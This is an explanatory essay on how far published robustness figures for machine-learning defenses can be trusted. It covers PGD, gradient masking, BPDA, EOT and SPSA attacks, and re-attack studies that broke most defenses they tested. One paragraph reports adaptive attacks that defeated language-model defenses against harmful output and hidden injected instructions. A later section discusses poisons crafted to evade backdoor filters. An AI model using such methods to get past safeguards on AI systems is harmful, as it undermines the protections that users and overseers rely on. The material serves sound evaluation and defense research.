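# How Much Weight Empirical Robustness Results Deserve When Published Defenses Are Routinely Broken

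## What a robustness result claims and what an attack can show

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. Its best-known subject is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a model gives a wrong output. In a typical case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a truck because someone has changed the pixel values by too little for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defenses against such inputs. They usually support a defense by running known attacks against the defended model and reporting how often it still answers correctly.

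*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a history of defenses that their designers tested against fairly weak attackers and that stronger attacks later defeated. It adds that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind cryptographers can sometimes give, so people adopt most defenses because they appear to work. When a paper reports that a defended classifier keeps 60% accuracy under attack, an assessor must therefore decide how far to trust that figure.

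### The terms of the claim

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, and the altered inputs are called adversarial examples. A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker adds or modifies some of the training data, for instance so that the model later mislabels any image containing a certain pattern. Evasion of image classifiers is the easiest case to state exactly.

No defense can resist an attacker who can overwrite the model's weights or replace the whole image with another. A defense therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

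For images, the threat model usually limits the attacker with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to an input. The change is measured with a norm, a rule for turning many pixel changes into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget allows a big change in a few places if the rest of the image stays the same. The standard example is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three color values each) on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by at most 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, which some papers use, the same budget is 8/255, or roughly 0.031.

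That leaves up to 17 whole-number settings for each of the 3,072 values. The number of permitted images around a single original can therefore have up to 3,780 digits, so nobody can try them all.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works inside and can at most submit inputs and read outputs, which is closer to the position of an outsider using a commercial service. Gray-box settings lie in between. Carlini and colleagues nonetheless recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 1883 that security should not depend on hiding the design. They allow small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them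 by querying the system. For example, a defense may use a new random number for each input, but not a single random vector added to every output, because an attacker can recover that vector by subtraction.

The designer of an adaptive attack studies a particular defense and builds the attack around it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited value, and most problems with published robustness figures come from relying on such tests.

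### Searching for the worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst allowed change. If f is the model, x an input, y its correct label and δ the change that the attacker makes, then

robust accuracy = the share of pairs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A robustness claim is hard to test because it covers every allowed change to an input. Researchers can estimate ordinary accuracy by counting errors on a few hundred inputs, but a random sample of changes is unlikely to include the worst one. Evaluators therefore use attacks to search for it and report empirical robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the attacks they ran.

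The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool. It uses the model's loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. An attacker wants the loss to be as high as possible inside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD repeats the following step:

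xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) ) )

The search begins at a random point x₀ within the budget around the original image. At each step the attacker computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for each of the image's 3,072 numbers, the direction in which a small change raises the loss and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each number separately and so lets every number move by the full step. The step size α sets how far each number moves, and the projection, Proj, pulls back any number that has left the budget. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker checks whether the model now gives a wrong label. For other norms, only the step direction and the projection change.

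If a color's original value is 100 and the budget is 8, the attack can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. With a step size of 2, a random start at 103 and a gradient that stays positive, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. Mądry and colleagues used this budget and step size on CIFAR-10 with seven steps, so a value could travel up to 14 levels in a range 16 wide.

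PGD follows the local gradient to increase the loss, with no guarantee of reaching the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not find much higher losses. They also conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. The small network still classified an image of an eight correctly after 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts, but an exhaustive search within the same perturbation limit found a version that it classified as a two. PGD can fail more badly under gradient masking, where a defense makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial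 examples.

### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack on an image proves that the model is not robust on that image, but another attack might still succeed after one fails. Empirical robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy for the same inputs. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's output, so the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound.

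Suppose a defended model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly without an attack, and a first attack leaves 500 correct. The designers could accurately report 50% accuracy under that attack. A second, stronger attack on the same model leaves only 200 correct. The model's robust accuracy was therefore never above 20%, and the first attack failed to find adversarial examples for at least 300 images that had them. A verifier then certifies 150 of those 200 images as robust, which puts the true figure between 15% and 20%. The other 50 are undecided because no attack has succeeded on them and no proof covers them.

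| Evidence on the same 1,000 images | Images still correct | What follows for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | at most 90% |
| First attack | 500 | at most 50% |
| Stronger attack | 200 | at most 20% |
| Certificates | 150 | at least 15% |

Two details of the counting can mislead readers. An assessor should count an image as lost if either attack succeeds on it, so the ceiling would be below 20% if the first attack had succeeded on some images that the second missed. A paper that counts only the 900 images the model originally classified correctly would report the same 200 survivors as 22.2%.

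Measured robust accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated against it as it trains. It scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% against an attack that takes a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and 45.8% against twenty. Testing only with the single-step attack would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

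Occasionally the two bounds meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) translated a classifier of handwritten digits into a set of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, one for each unit that an allowed change could switch on or off. They then used a solver to search for any permitted input that the classifier would mislabel. With a budget of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the rest, so the robust accuracy on that test set was exactly 95.62%. This type of verifier is complete, meaning that it decides every image if given enough time. Incomplete verifiers check a looser region that contains all the model's possible outputs. They run faster but fail to certify some robust images.

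A gap between accuracy under attack and the verified lower bound may come from weak attacks, loose verification, or both. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a test on models trained to be easy to verify. Correcting known weaknesses in PGD lowered the measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points, so weak attacks had caused at least part of the gap. For one model, the correction brought measured accuracy within 0.46 points of the verified lower bound.

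Certificates could spare assessors much of this trouble, but for a long time they took a lot of compute and guaranteed little robustness. Gowal and colleagues set a record in 2018 by certifying about 32% of CIFAR-10 test images at a perturbation size of 8/255. When their exact solver ran out of time on an image, they tried a looser method and counted the image as uncertified only if that failed too. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the best defenses without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness than those with proofs. They also pointed out that a certificate covers specific inputs and proves nothing about new ones. Experiments with attacks have remained the main evidence for most defenses.

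### What "broken" means

When a later paper reports breaking a defense, it may have disproved all of the defense's claimed robustness, some of it, or none. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-attacked thirteen published defenses to show that the reported accuracies were too high, not to reduce accuracy to zero. For most of the thirteen, the attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model, which means that the defense had added no robustness. A defense that falls well below its reported accuracy but stays above the baseline does add some robustness, though less than its designers thought. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) made a similar distinction, describing six defenses as completely circumvented and one as partially circumvented. One of the "completely" circumvented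 defenses still had 9% accuracy, and the partially circumvented one kept 55%.

An attack can also succeed by going outside the stated claim. If a defense is claimed to resist changes of ℓ2 size up to 1.5, and someone defeats it with changes limited in the ℓ∞ norm instead, Carlini and colleagues regard the result as useful research but not as a break, because the claim did not cover such changes. This standard is fair to the designers but less reassuring to an assessor, since real attackers need not stay within the threat model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing webpages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Among these, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than gradient methods.

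For judging a published robustness figure, it is most useful to call a defense "broken" if a later attack, within the defense's own threat model, showed it to be far less robust than claimed. Studies differ on how large that gap must be, so a count of broken defenses means little unless the threshold is given.

### From a failed attack to a justified claim

Engineers who must justify trust in a critical system often write an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system has a stated property. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, evidence at the leaves and argument steps in between. For an image classifier, the claim might be that no white-box attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push accuracy below 40%. The evidence might be a set of PGD runs that left 46% of images correctly classified. The argument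 has to get from "these attacks failed" to "every allowed attack would fail", and most specific reasons for doubt, which assurance engineers call defeaters, concern that step.

The step is hard because, as Athalye and colleagues observe, a defender must show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Bloomfield and Rushby weigh evidence by asking how probable it would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. Evidence that would probably turn up either way hardly supports the claim.

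A defense's survival is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the test was likely to find a break if one existed. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the faulty system passes more than 99.9% of the time, while a perfect one always passes. Passing therefore gives an assessor almost no evidence about which system was tested.

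Engineers tune off-the-shelf attacks on older defenses, and Carlini and colleagues warn that such an attack may well perform poorly or fail on a new defense for reasons unrelated to robustness. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar problem with a test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether a test has passed. If a system's requirements have changed since its oracle was validated, even thorough validation is no evidence that the oracle judges the changed requirements correctly. So when an off-the-shelf attack leaves 60% of images correctly classified, an assessor learns that robust accuracy on those images is at most 60%. To conclude anything stronger, the assessor needs to know how often evaluations of that kind have failed to break defenses that could be broken.

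## The record of published defenses attacked by other researchers

The most direct way to learn how often evaluations miss a successful attack is to take a defense that other researchers published, design an attack for it, and compare the result with the one its designers reported. Four such studies, published between 2017 and 2025, cover 44 defenses.

### Four re-attack studies

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose this type of defense. A detector only has to notice that an image has been altered, so that the system can reject it instead of trying to label it correctly.

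Two of the detectors work in nearly the same way. Each is a neural network trained to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner first attacked a classifier of handwritten digits without trying to evade the detectors, which caught 98.5% and 98% of the altered images. They then attacked the classifier and the detector together and succeeded every time. The average ℓ2 distance between the original and altered images rose only slightly, from 2.05 without a detector to 2.26 with one detector and 2.31 with the other.

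Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image collections. Six of them did much worse than their designers believed even against an attacker who ignored the detector. According to *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), the designers of seven detectors had released no source code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. This is a weakness of the study, because a rebuilt defense may be weaker than the original.

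Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defense. Under attack, six of the seven lost nearly all their accuracy, with five falling to 5% or less. The attack on the seventh, Defense-GAN, only partly succeeded.

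They could not reduce the accuracy claimed for the other two defenses. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy under attack. The other was a variant of it, whose claim survived largely because it was modest. Its designers had claimed only 16% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation budget, where the method of Mądry and colleagues scored over 70%.

Tramèr and colleagues drew their thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Where two defenses rested on the same idea, they kept only one. They had the source code for all thirteen, so they didn't have to rely on rebuilt versions that might differ from the originals. They sent their findings to the teams that designed the defenses, and twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed them.

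*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked twelve defenses meant to keep language models from producing harmful content or obeying a third party's hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the defenses.

| Study | How the researchers chose defenses | Number | What counted as a break | Result |
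|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Detectors from the first seven papers to propose them | 10 | Attack evades the detector; added distortion reported | All 10 evaded; 5 added no robustness, 3 a little, 2 some on simple images only |
| Athalye and colleagues | All uncertified defenses at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness | 9 | Accuracy below the claim, within the defense's threat model | 6 fully circumvented, 1 partly, 2 claims not reduced |
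| Tramèr and colleagues | One per idea, from three conferences | 13 | Robustness well below the published result | All 13 circumvented, most down to the level of a baseline model |
| Nasr and colleagues | Language-model defenses covering a wide range of techniques | 12 | High attack success rate | Above 90% for most |

These counts depend on what qualifies as broken. The 2017 count is five out of ten if it includes only detectors that add no robustness, and the 2018 count is six out of nine if it excludes partial breaks.

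### A break from start to finish

One of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study is an ensemble, a group of models that produce a joint answer. Pang and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019, trained several networks together and added a term to the training objective that encourages them to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. If one network's second choice for a picture of a cat is "dog" and another's is "truck", a small change that pushes the first network toward "dog" may do little to the second, so an attacker should find it harder to mislead the group.

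The designers reported that their strongest ensemble had 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. They ran many attacks, but PGD and two of the others are so similar that if one fails, the rest will probably fail too. All three took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed two odd results in the paper. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a state-of-the-art adversarially trained model. PGD also tended to do worse than a similar attack that starts from the original image instead of a random point. The step length may explain this. Ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, can move a pixel value from its original setting to the edge of the permitted range. But that range is twice the budget wide, so a value that starts near one edge cannot reach the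 other.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. They strengthened the attack in stages, using the designers' code and trained models.

| Attack on the same ensemble | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' published result | 48% |
| PGD with steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
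| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no further difference. For the images on which PGD failed, they switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered image the model already gets wrong. It then moves along the border between right and wrong answers toward the original, to find a version within the budget.

Tramèr and colleagues eliminated 38 of the 48 percentage points by running one of the designers' own attacks with more and longer steps. The published figure had mostly measured how soon the attack stopped. Going from 10 steps to 250 takes about 25 times as much computation, which is practical for a small network.

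Other defenses in the study kept more of their accuracy. Mixup Inference blends each input with other images and averages the model's answers. Its designers' adaptive attack left it with roughly 57% accuracy, but a better attack reduced this to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the underlying model scored without the defense. That model had already gone through a form of adversarial training, so an assessor who looked only at the 43.9% might credit the blending with robustness that came from the training.

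Asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses a separate detector for each class, was harder to break, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. Their attacks lowered accuracy from 55% to 37% in one version of the defense and from 30% to 11% in the other. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, which is partly why they thought they were close to the defense's true accuracy under attack.

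Some defenses made a model weaker, so an assessor can't assume that an extra layer of defense will at worst do nothing. Athalye and colleagues found this with thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, while adversarial training alone gave about 50%. The designers had trained the model against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues found the same effect in two of the thirteen defenses they attacked. One of the two had a claimed accuracy of 50.0%, which their attack reduced to 0.16%.

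### Poisoning, backdoor and privacy defenses

Nasr and colleagues describe a similar trend outside evasion. They cite two papers on defenses against backdoors, two on defenses against poisoning, and six on unlearning, which aims to remove something a model has learned. They also cite two on defenses against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. One of these is by Aerni and colleagues (2024).

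A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from poisoned training data. Some defenders look for backdoors in the model's internal representation of that data. They assume that poisoned and clean examples of a class form separate clusters there, a property called latent separability, which would let them find and delete the poisoned cluster. Qi and colleagues examined this assumption in a 2023 paper that Nasr and colleagues cite.

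A test with existing poisons can show only that those poisons form a separate cluster. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for poisoned examples that fall among the clean ones. Similarly, if a filter removes unusual training examples, the attacker can try to make the poison look ordinary. A poisoning defense therefore needs an adaptive test as much as an evasion defense does. The listed papers show that researchers have broken defenses in these fields, but not how often such attacks succeed, because there is no count of the defenses that researchers attacked and failed to break.

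In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained face classifier to reconstruct recognizable pictures of the people in its training data. The attacker searches through the faces that an image generator can produce for one that the classifier assigns to the target person. Researchers measure leakage as the share of reconstructions that an independent classifier recognizes as that person. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed only the attack's loss function and its learning rate. They raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each search step, tenfold.

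The table gives some of their results for one network design on FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs. The last column shows the highest leakage across the standard attack and two adapted versions.

| Model | Leakage under the standard attack | Highest leakage |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

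The undefended model also leaked more under the better attacks, so comparing a defense only with its own earlier score would be misleading. NegLS's advantage over no defense shrank from about 72 percentage points to 28. On FaceScrub, every defense in the study still leaked less than the undefended model, but on a second collection, CelebA, a defense called MID leaked more (78.1% against 69.5%). For most of these defenses, the standard attack had understated the leakage, but the defense still reduced it.

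The choice of classifier used for scoring can also hide a defense's failure. For one adversarially trained model, the usual independent classifier recognized 43.0% of the reconstructed faces. When Smith and colleagues scored the same pictures with an adversarially trained classifier, it recognized 90.1%.

### From a list of breaks to a base rate

On the loosest definition of a break, the four re-attack studies found breaks in 42 of 44 defenses, or 95%. The record does not support using that figure as the base rate of breaks (the share of defenses in a defined group that someone later broke) to give a new defense a 5% chance of holding up.

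Attackers choose their targets, and a researcher who is about to spend weeks on an attack has good reason to pick a defense that looks breakable. Tramèr and colleagues limited this problem by choosing their thirteen defenses before they knew the results and reporting all thirteen. They also included at least one defense that they expected to survive. Still, they were looking for instructive examples rather than a random sample. If they had drawn thirteen conference defenses at random and broken every one, we could say with 95% confidence that more than 79% of conference defenses are breakable, but that calculation doesn't apply to a sample that wasn't random.

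The breaks are also less independent than they appear from the count. The seven defenses that fell in the 2018 study all depended on obfuscated gradients, so a few attack techniques were enough to break them all. Their failure is strong evidence against other defenses with the same weakness, but much weaker evidence against defenses without it. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this overlap by choosing one defense per idea, but their count then measures how many ideas fail rather than how many papers do. If ten papers use an idea that fails and one paper uses an idea that works, half of the ideas are broken but 91% of the papers are. Some overlap also remained, since three of their thirteen defenses were ensembles and they later found that some of the defenses they chose failed in similar ways.

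The four studies also share an author, Nicholas Carlini, so the record shows what a small group of specialists can do with defenses that interest them. That is useful to an assessor who worries about expert attackers, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary evaluator would have found the same breaks.

Many failed attacks probably go unreported too. Researchers have little reason to write one up, because it may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough, whereas a successful attack settles a question and can be published. Each unpublished failure leaves a surviving defense out of the count, and nobody knows how many there are. Athalye and colleagues did report the two claims they could not reduce, but only because they had committed to covering a whole group of defenses.

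The largest gap in the record comes from defenses that no outsider has tried to break. Suppose that a field has published 100 defenses, and outsiders have attacked 20 of them and broken 18, a rate of 90%. The share of all 100 that a capable attacker could break might be as low as 18%, if the two survivors and the 80 untested defenses are all sound, or as high as 98%, if every untested defense could be broken. To narrow that range, an assessor has to assume something about why outsiders attacked those 20. The 90% rate may be too high for the whole field if attackers prefer easy targets, or too low if they prefer prominent defenses and those are better than the ones they ignore.

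Attacking nearly every defense from one venue avoids much of this. Athalye and colleagues chose defenses by a rule that did not depend on how weak they looked, and attacked every one that met it, so their count includes the defenses that survived. They broke seven of the nine (78%) at least partly and six (67%) fully. One of the nine papers proposed a detection method that its authors said they had not intended as a defense. Without it, the rate of at least partial breaks is six out of eight (75%).

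The break rate still depends on which defenses are counted. Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. If an assessor adds those three and treats them as unbroken, the rate drops to seven out of twelve, or 58%. Someone could easily report that figure as "the share of ICLR 2018 defenses that were broken", but it would be the wrong one for judging a defense that claims white-box security without a proof.

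Nine defenses is also a small sample. If they were random draws from a larger population of similar defenses, the 95% confidence interval around the 78% break rate would run from 40% to 97%. The real uncertainty is greater because the seven broken defenses shared a weakness. All nine also come from one conference in one year, and designers have since changed how they test. The breaks of 2020 and 2025 show that published figures could still be badly wrong after 2018, but not whether the break rate had gone up or down. Any such rate can also rise later, since a defense that survives one study may be broken in the next.

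Based on the 2018 figures, a new image-classifier defense that has no proof and has been tested only by its designers can more defensibly be given a starting estimate of two-thirds to four-fifths for its chance of being broken than one of 95%. An assessor should lean toward the higher end if the defense was chosen for having the best published score, because such a score can reflect either a strong defense or weak attacks. Smith and colleagues found the largest increases in leakage among the defenses that had reported the strongest privacy. Part of that is arithmetic, because leakage cannot exceed 100%, which leaves a defense at 10.5% much more room to multiply than one at 75.4%. But the increases were also larger in percentage points for the two defenses in the table with the lowest leakage under the standard attack, TL-DMI (31 points) and NegLS (59 points), than for BiDO (12 points).

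## How an attack can fail against a weak defense

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, defined a measure of how far an attack understates a model's weakness, which they called obscurity. If L is a model's average loss under the worst allowed changes and L̂ is its average loss under a particular attack, then

obscurity to that attack = L − L̂

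We usually can't compute L, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it, and so on the obscurity. The same reasoning works with accuracy. PixelDefend, a defense that cleans up each image with a generative model before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but less than 10% under a stronger attack, so at least 65 percentage points of its apparent robustness were obscurity. A denoising defense for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% to 0%. For the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, the stronger attack showed only that the obscurity was above zero.

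Gradient masking is a common cause of such gaps, because PGD can only climb toward a higher loss if the gradient points there.

### A gradient that rounds to zero

A classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_y = e^(z_y) / Σⱼ e^(z_j)

PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Take a model with two classes, cat and truck, and let m = z_cat − z_truck be the cat's lead. For a picture of a cat, the loss and its gradient are

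L = log(1 + e^(−m))

∂L/∂xᵢ = −(∂m/∂xᵢ) / (1 + e^m)

Suppose the lead on the original image is 200, and each of the 3,072 color values lowers it by 0.01 for every level it moves in the harmful direction. Moving all of them seven levels in that direction lowers the lead by 3,072 × 7 × 0.01, or about 215, so the model labels the cat a truck. The change is within a budget of 8 levels.

PGD would not find this image. The gradient for each color value is about 0.01 × e^(−200), or 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁹. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so the attack stays where it started no matter how many steps it takes or how large they are. Random starts don't help either, because thousands of random moves mostly cancel out and typically shift the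 lead by only two or three.

The remedy is to change the loss. Uesato and colleagues use a margin loss, which the attacker tries to lower and which turns negative when the model gives a wrong label:

J(x) = z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j

In the example, J is the lead m, and its gradient has size 0.01 for every color value. Four PGD steps of two levels each now reach the edge of the budget and bring the lead down to −46.

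This happened with defensive distillation, a published defense that trains a classifier in a way that saturates its softmax. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the defense for handwritten digits and measured 95% accuracy under the original type of attack, but 1% when the attack worked on the logits. Under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, accuracy was 99% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with a loss based on logits.

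The logit loss is sometimes the worse choice. Against another defense, which tries to detect adversarial examples, AutoPGD reduced accuracy to 3% with cross-entropy but only to 68% with the logit loss.

A margin loss can point an attack in the wrong direction because it is a difference between two terms, and the steeper term decides the direction even if it soon stops changing. Suppose the cat's logit exceeds the truck's by 4.5, and both depend on one color value. Raising that value lowers the cat's logit by 3 per level for two levels and then stops affecting it, while the truck's logit falls by 1 per level throughout. The attack therefore starts by raising the value, but the cat's lead drops only to 0.5 after two levels and then grows again. Lowering the value raises the cat's logit by 3 in the first level and no further, while the truck's logit rises by 1 per level. After eight levels the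 lead is 4.5 + 3 − 8 = −0.5, and the label is wrong.

At the original image, the gradient points mostly toward raising the value, so an attack that starts there gets stuck at 0.5. An attacker who began by raising only the truck's logit would succeed. The same imbalance can arise when an attacker adds a detector's score to the classifier's loss. If one term's gradient is a thousand times larger than the other's, the smaller one has almost no effect on the attack.

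### Missing, random and exploding gradients

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients and give a remedy for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because of numerical problems, as with the saturated softmax, or because part of the defense has no useful derivative. For example, a defense might round every color value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Both 100 and 101 become 96, so a very small change to the input doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

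Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this. Let g be the rounding step and f the classifier behind it. Because g(x) is close to x, the attacker treats the derivative of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker runs the whole defense forward, including the rounding, computes the gradient at 96, and applies it to the original value of 100. For a component that changes its input more drastically, the attacker finds a smooth function that approximates it and uses that function only to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in the forward pass too was far less effective and did not work at all against PixelDefend. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each step is slightly off.

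Stochastic gradients come from defenses that add randomness, for instance by shifting or rescaling each image at random. A gradient computed for one random shift may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many draws. If t is a random transformation, then

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(tₖ(x)), y)

Suppose the true slope for one color value is 0.1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, so the attack is close to a random walk. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and gives the correct sign 84% of the time, but takes a hundred times as much computation. Pintor and colleagues used this kind of averaging, called expectation over transformation (EOT), along with longer runs and a corrected implementation, against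 a defense that randomly transforms its inputs. The defense's accuracy under attack fell from 32% to 0%.

Averaging also helps against deterministic models whose output can jump after a tiny change to the image. One such defense, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer, and a tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest. Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 random points near the image and, with other corrections, reduced the defense's accuracy from 67% to 9%.

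Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense processes an input many times before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds together. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains, and if each round doubles it, it grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Athalye and colleagues solve this by reparameterization. Let g be the repeated processing. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged:

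x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z

The attacker then searches over z instead of x and computes gradients through f(h(z)), without differentiating through the loop. For example, if g moves each image to the nearest one in some restricted set, h can be a function that produces only images from that set.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker can also avoid gradients altogether. Uesato and colleagues adapted SPSA, an optimization method from 1992, which estimates a slope by trying two nearby inputs. At each step the attacker draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1 and computes

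ĝ = v · (J(x + cv) − J(x − cv)) / 2c

The attacker averages this estimate over many draws of v, then takes a step and projects the result back into the budget, as in PGD. Because c is not infinitesimal, the two inputs can lie on opposite sides of a rounding threshold, so the estimate can be nonzero even where the exact derivative is zero.

Gradient-free attacks such as SPSA can require a lot of computation. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports running SPSA with a batch size of 8,192 for 40 iterations on an adversarially trained model, or at least 327,680 model evaluations for each image the model still classified correctly. The model's accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. The two attacks usually reached similar losses, and SPSA rarely did better on any single image, as expected for a model with usable gradients.

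SPSA still depends on the loss. With the saturated softmax, the cross-entropy loss would round to zero at both inputs, so the estimated slope would also be zero. Attacks that use only the final label avoid this problem but need many more queries. Carlini and colleagues add that, as of 2019, gradient-free attacks did poorly against randomized models. A randomized model could therefore resist both PGD and SPSA without being robust.

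An attacker can also create adversarial examples for a similar model and reuse them against the defended one. Success is informative, but failure may only mean that the two models have different weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model that lost almost no accuracy under a transferred attack, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

### Symptoms of masked gradients

An assessor who cannot build a new attack can still look for results that should not occur together. Athalye and colleagues list five.

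| Symptom | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack searches further, so it has probably become stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can |
| An attack with no budget fails on some images | The attacker could replace the whole image, so accuracy should reach zero |
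| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Even 100,000 random points cover very little of the space, so a useful gradient should do better |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows |

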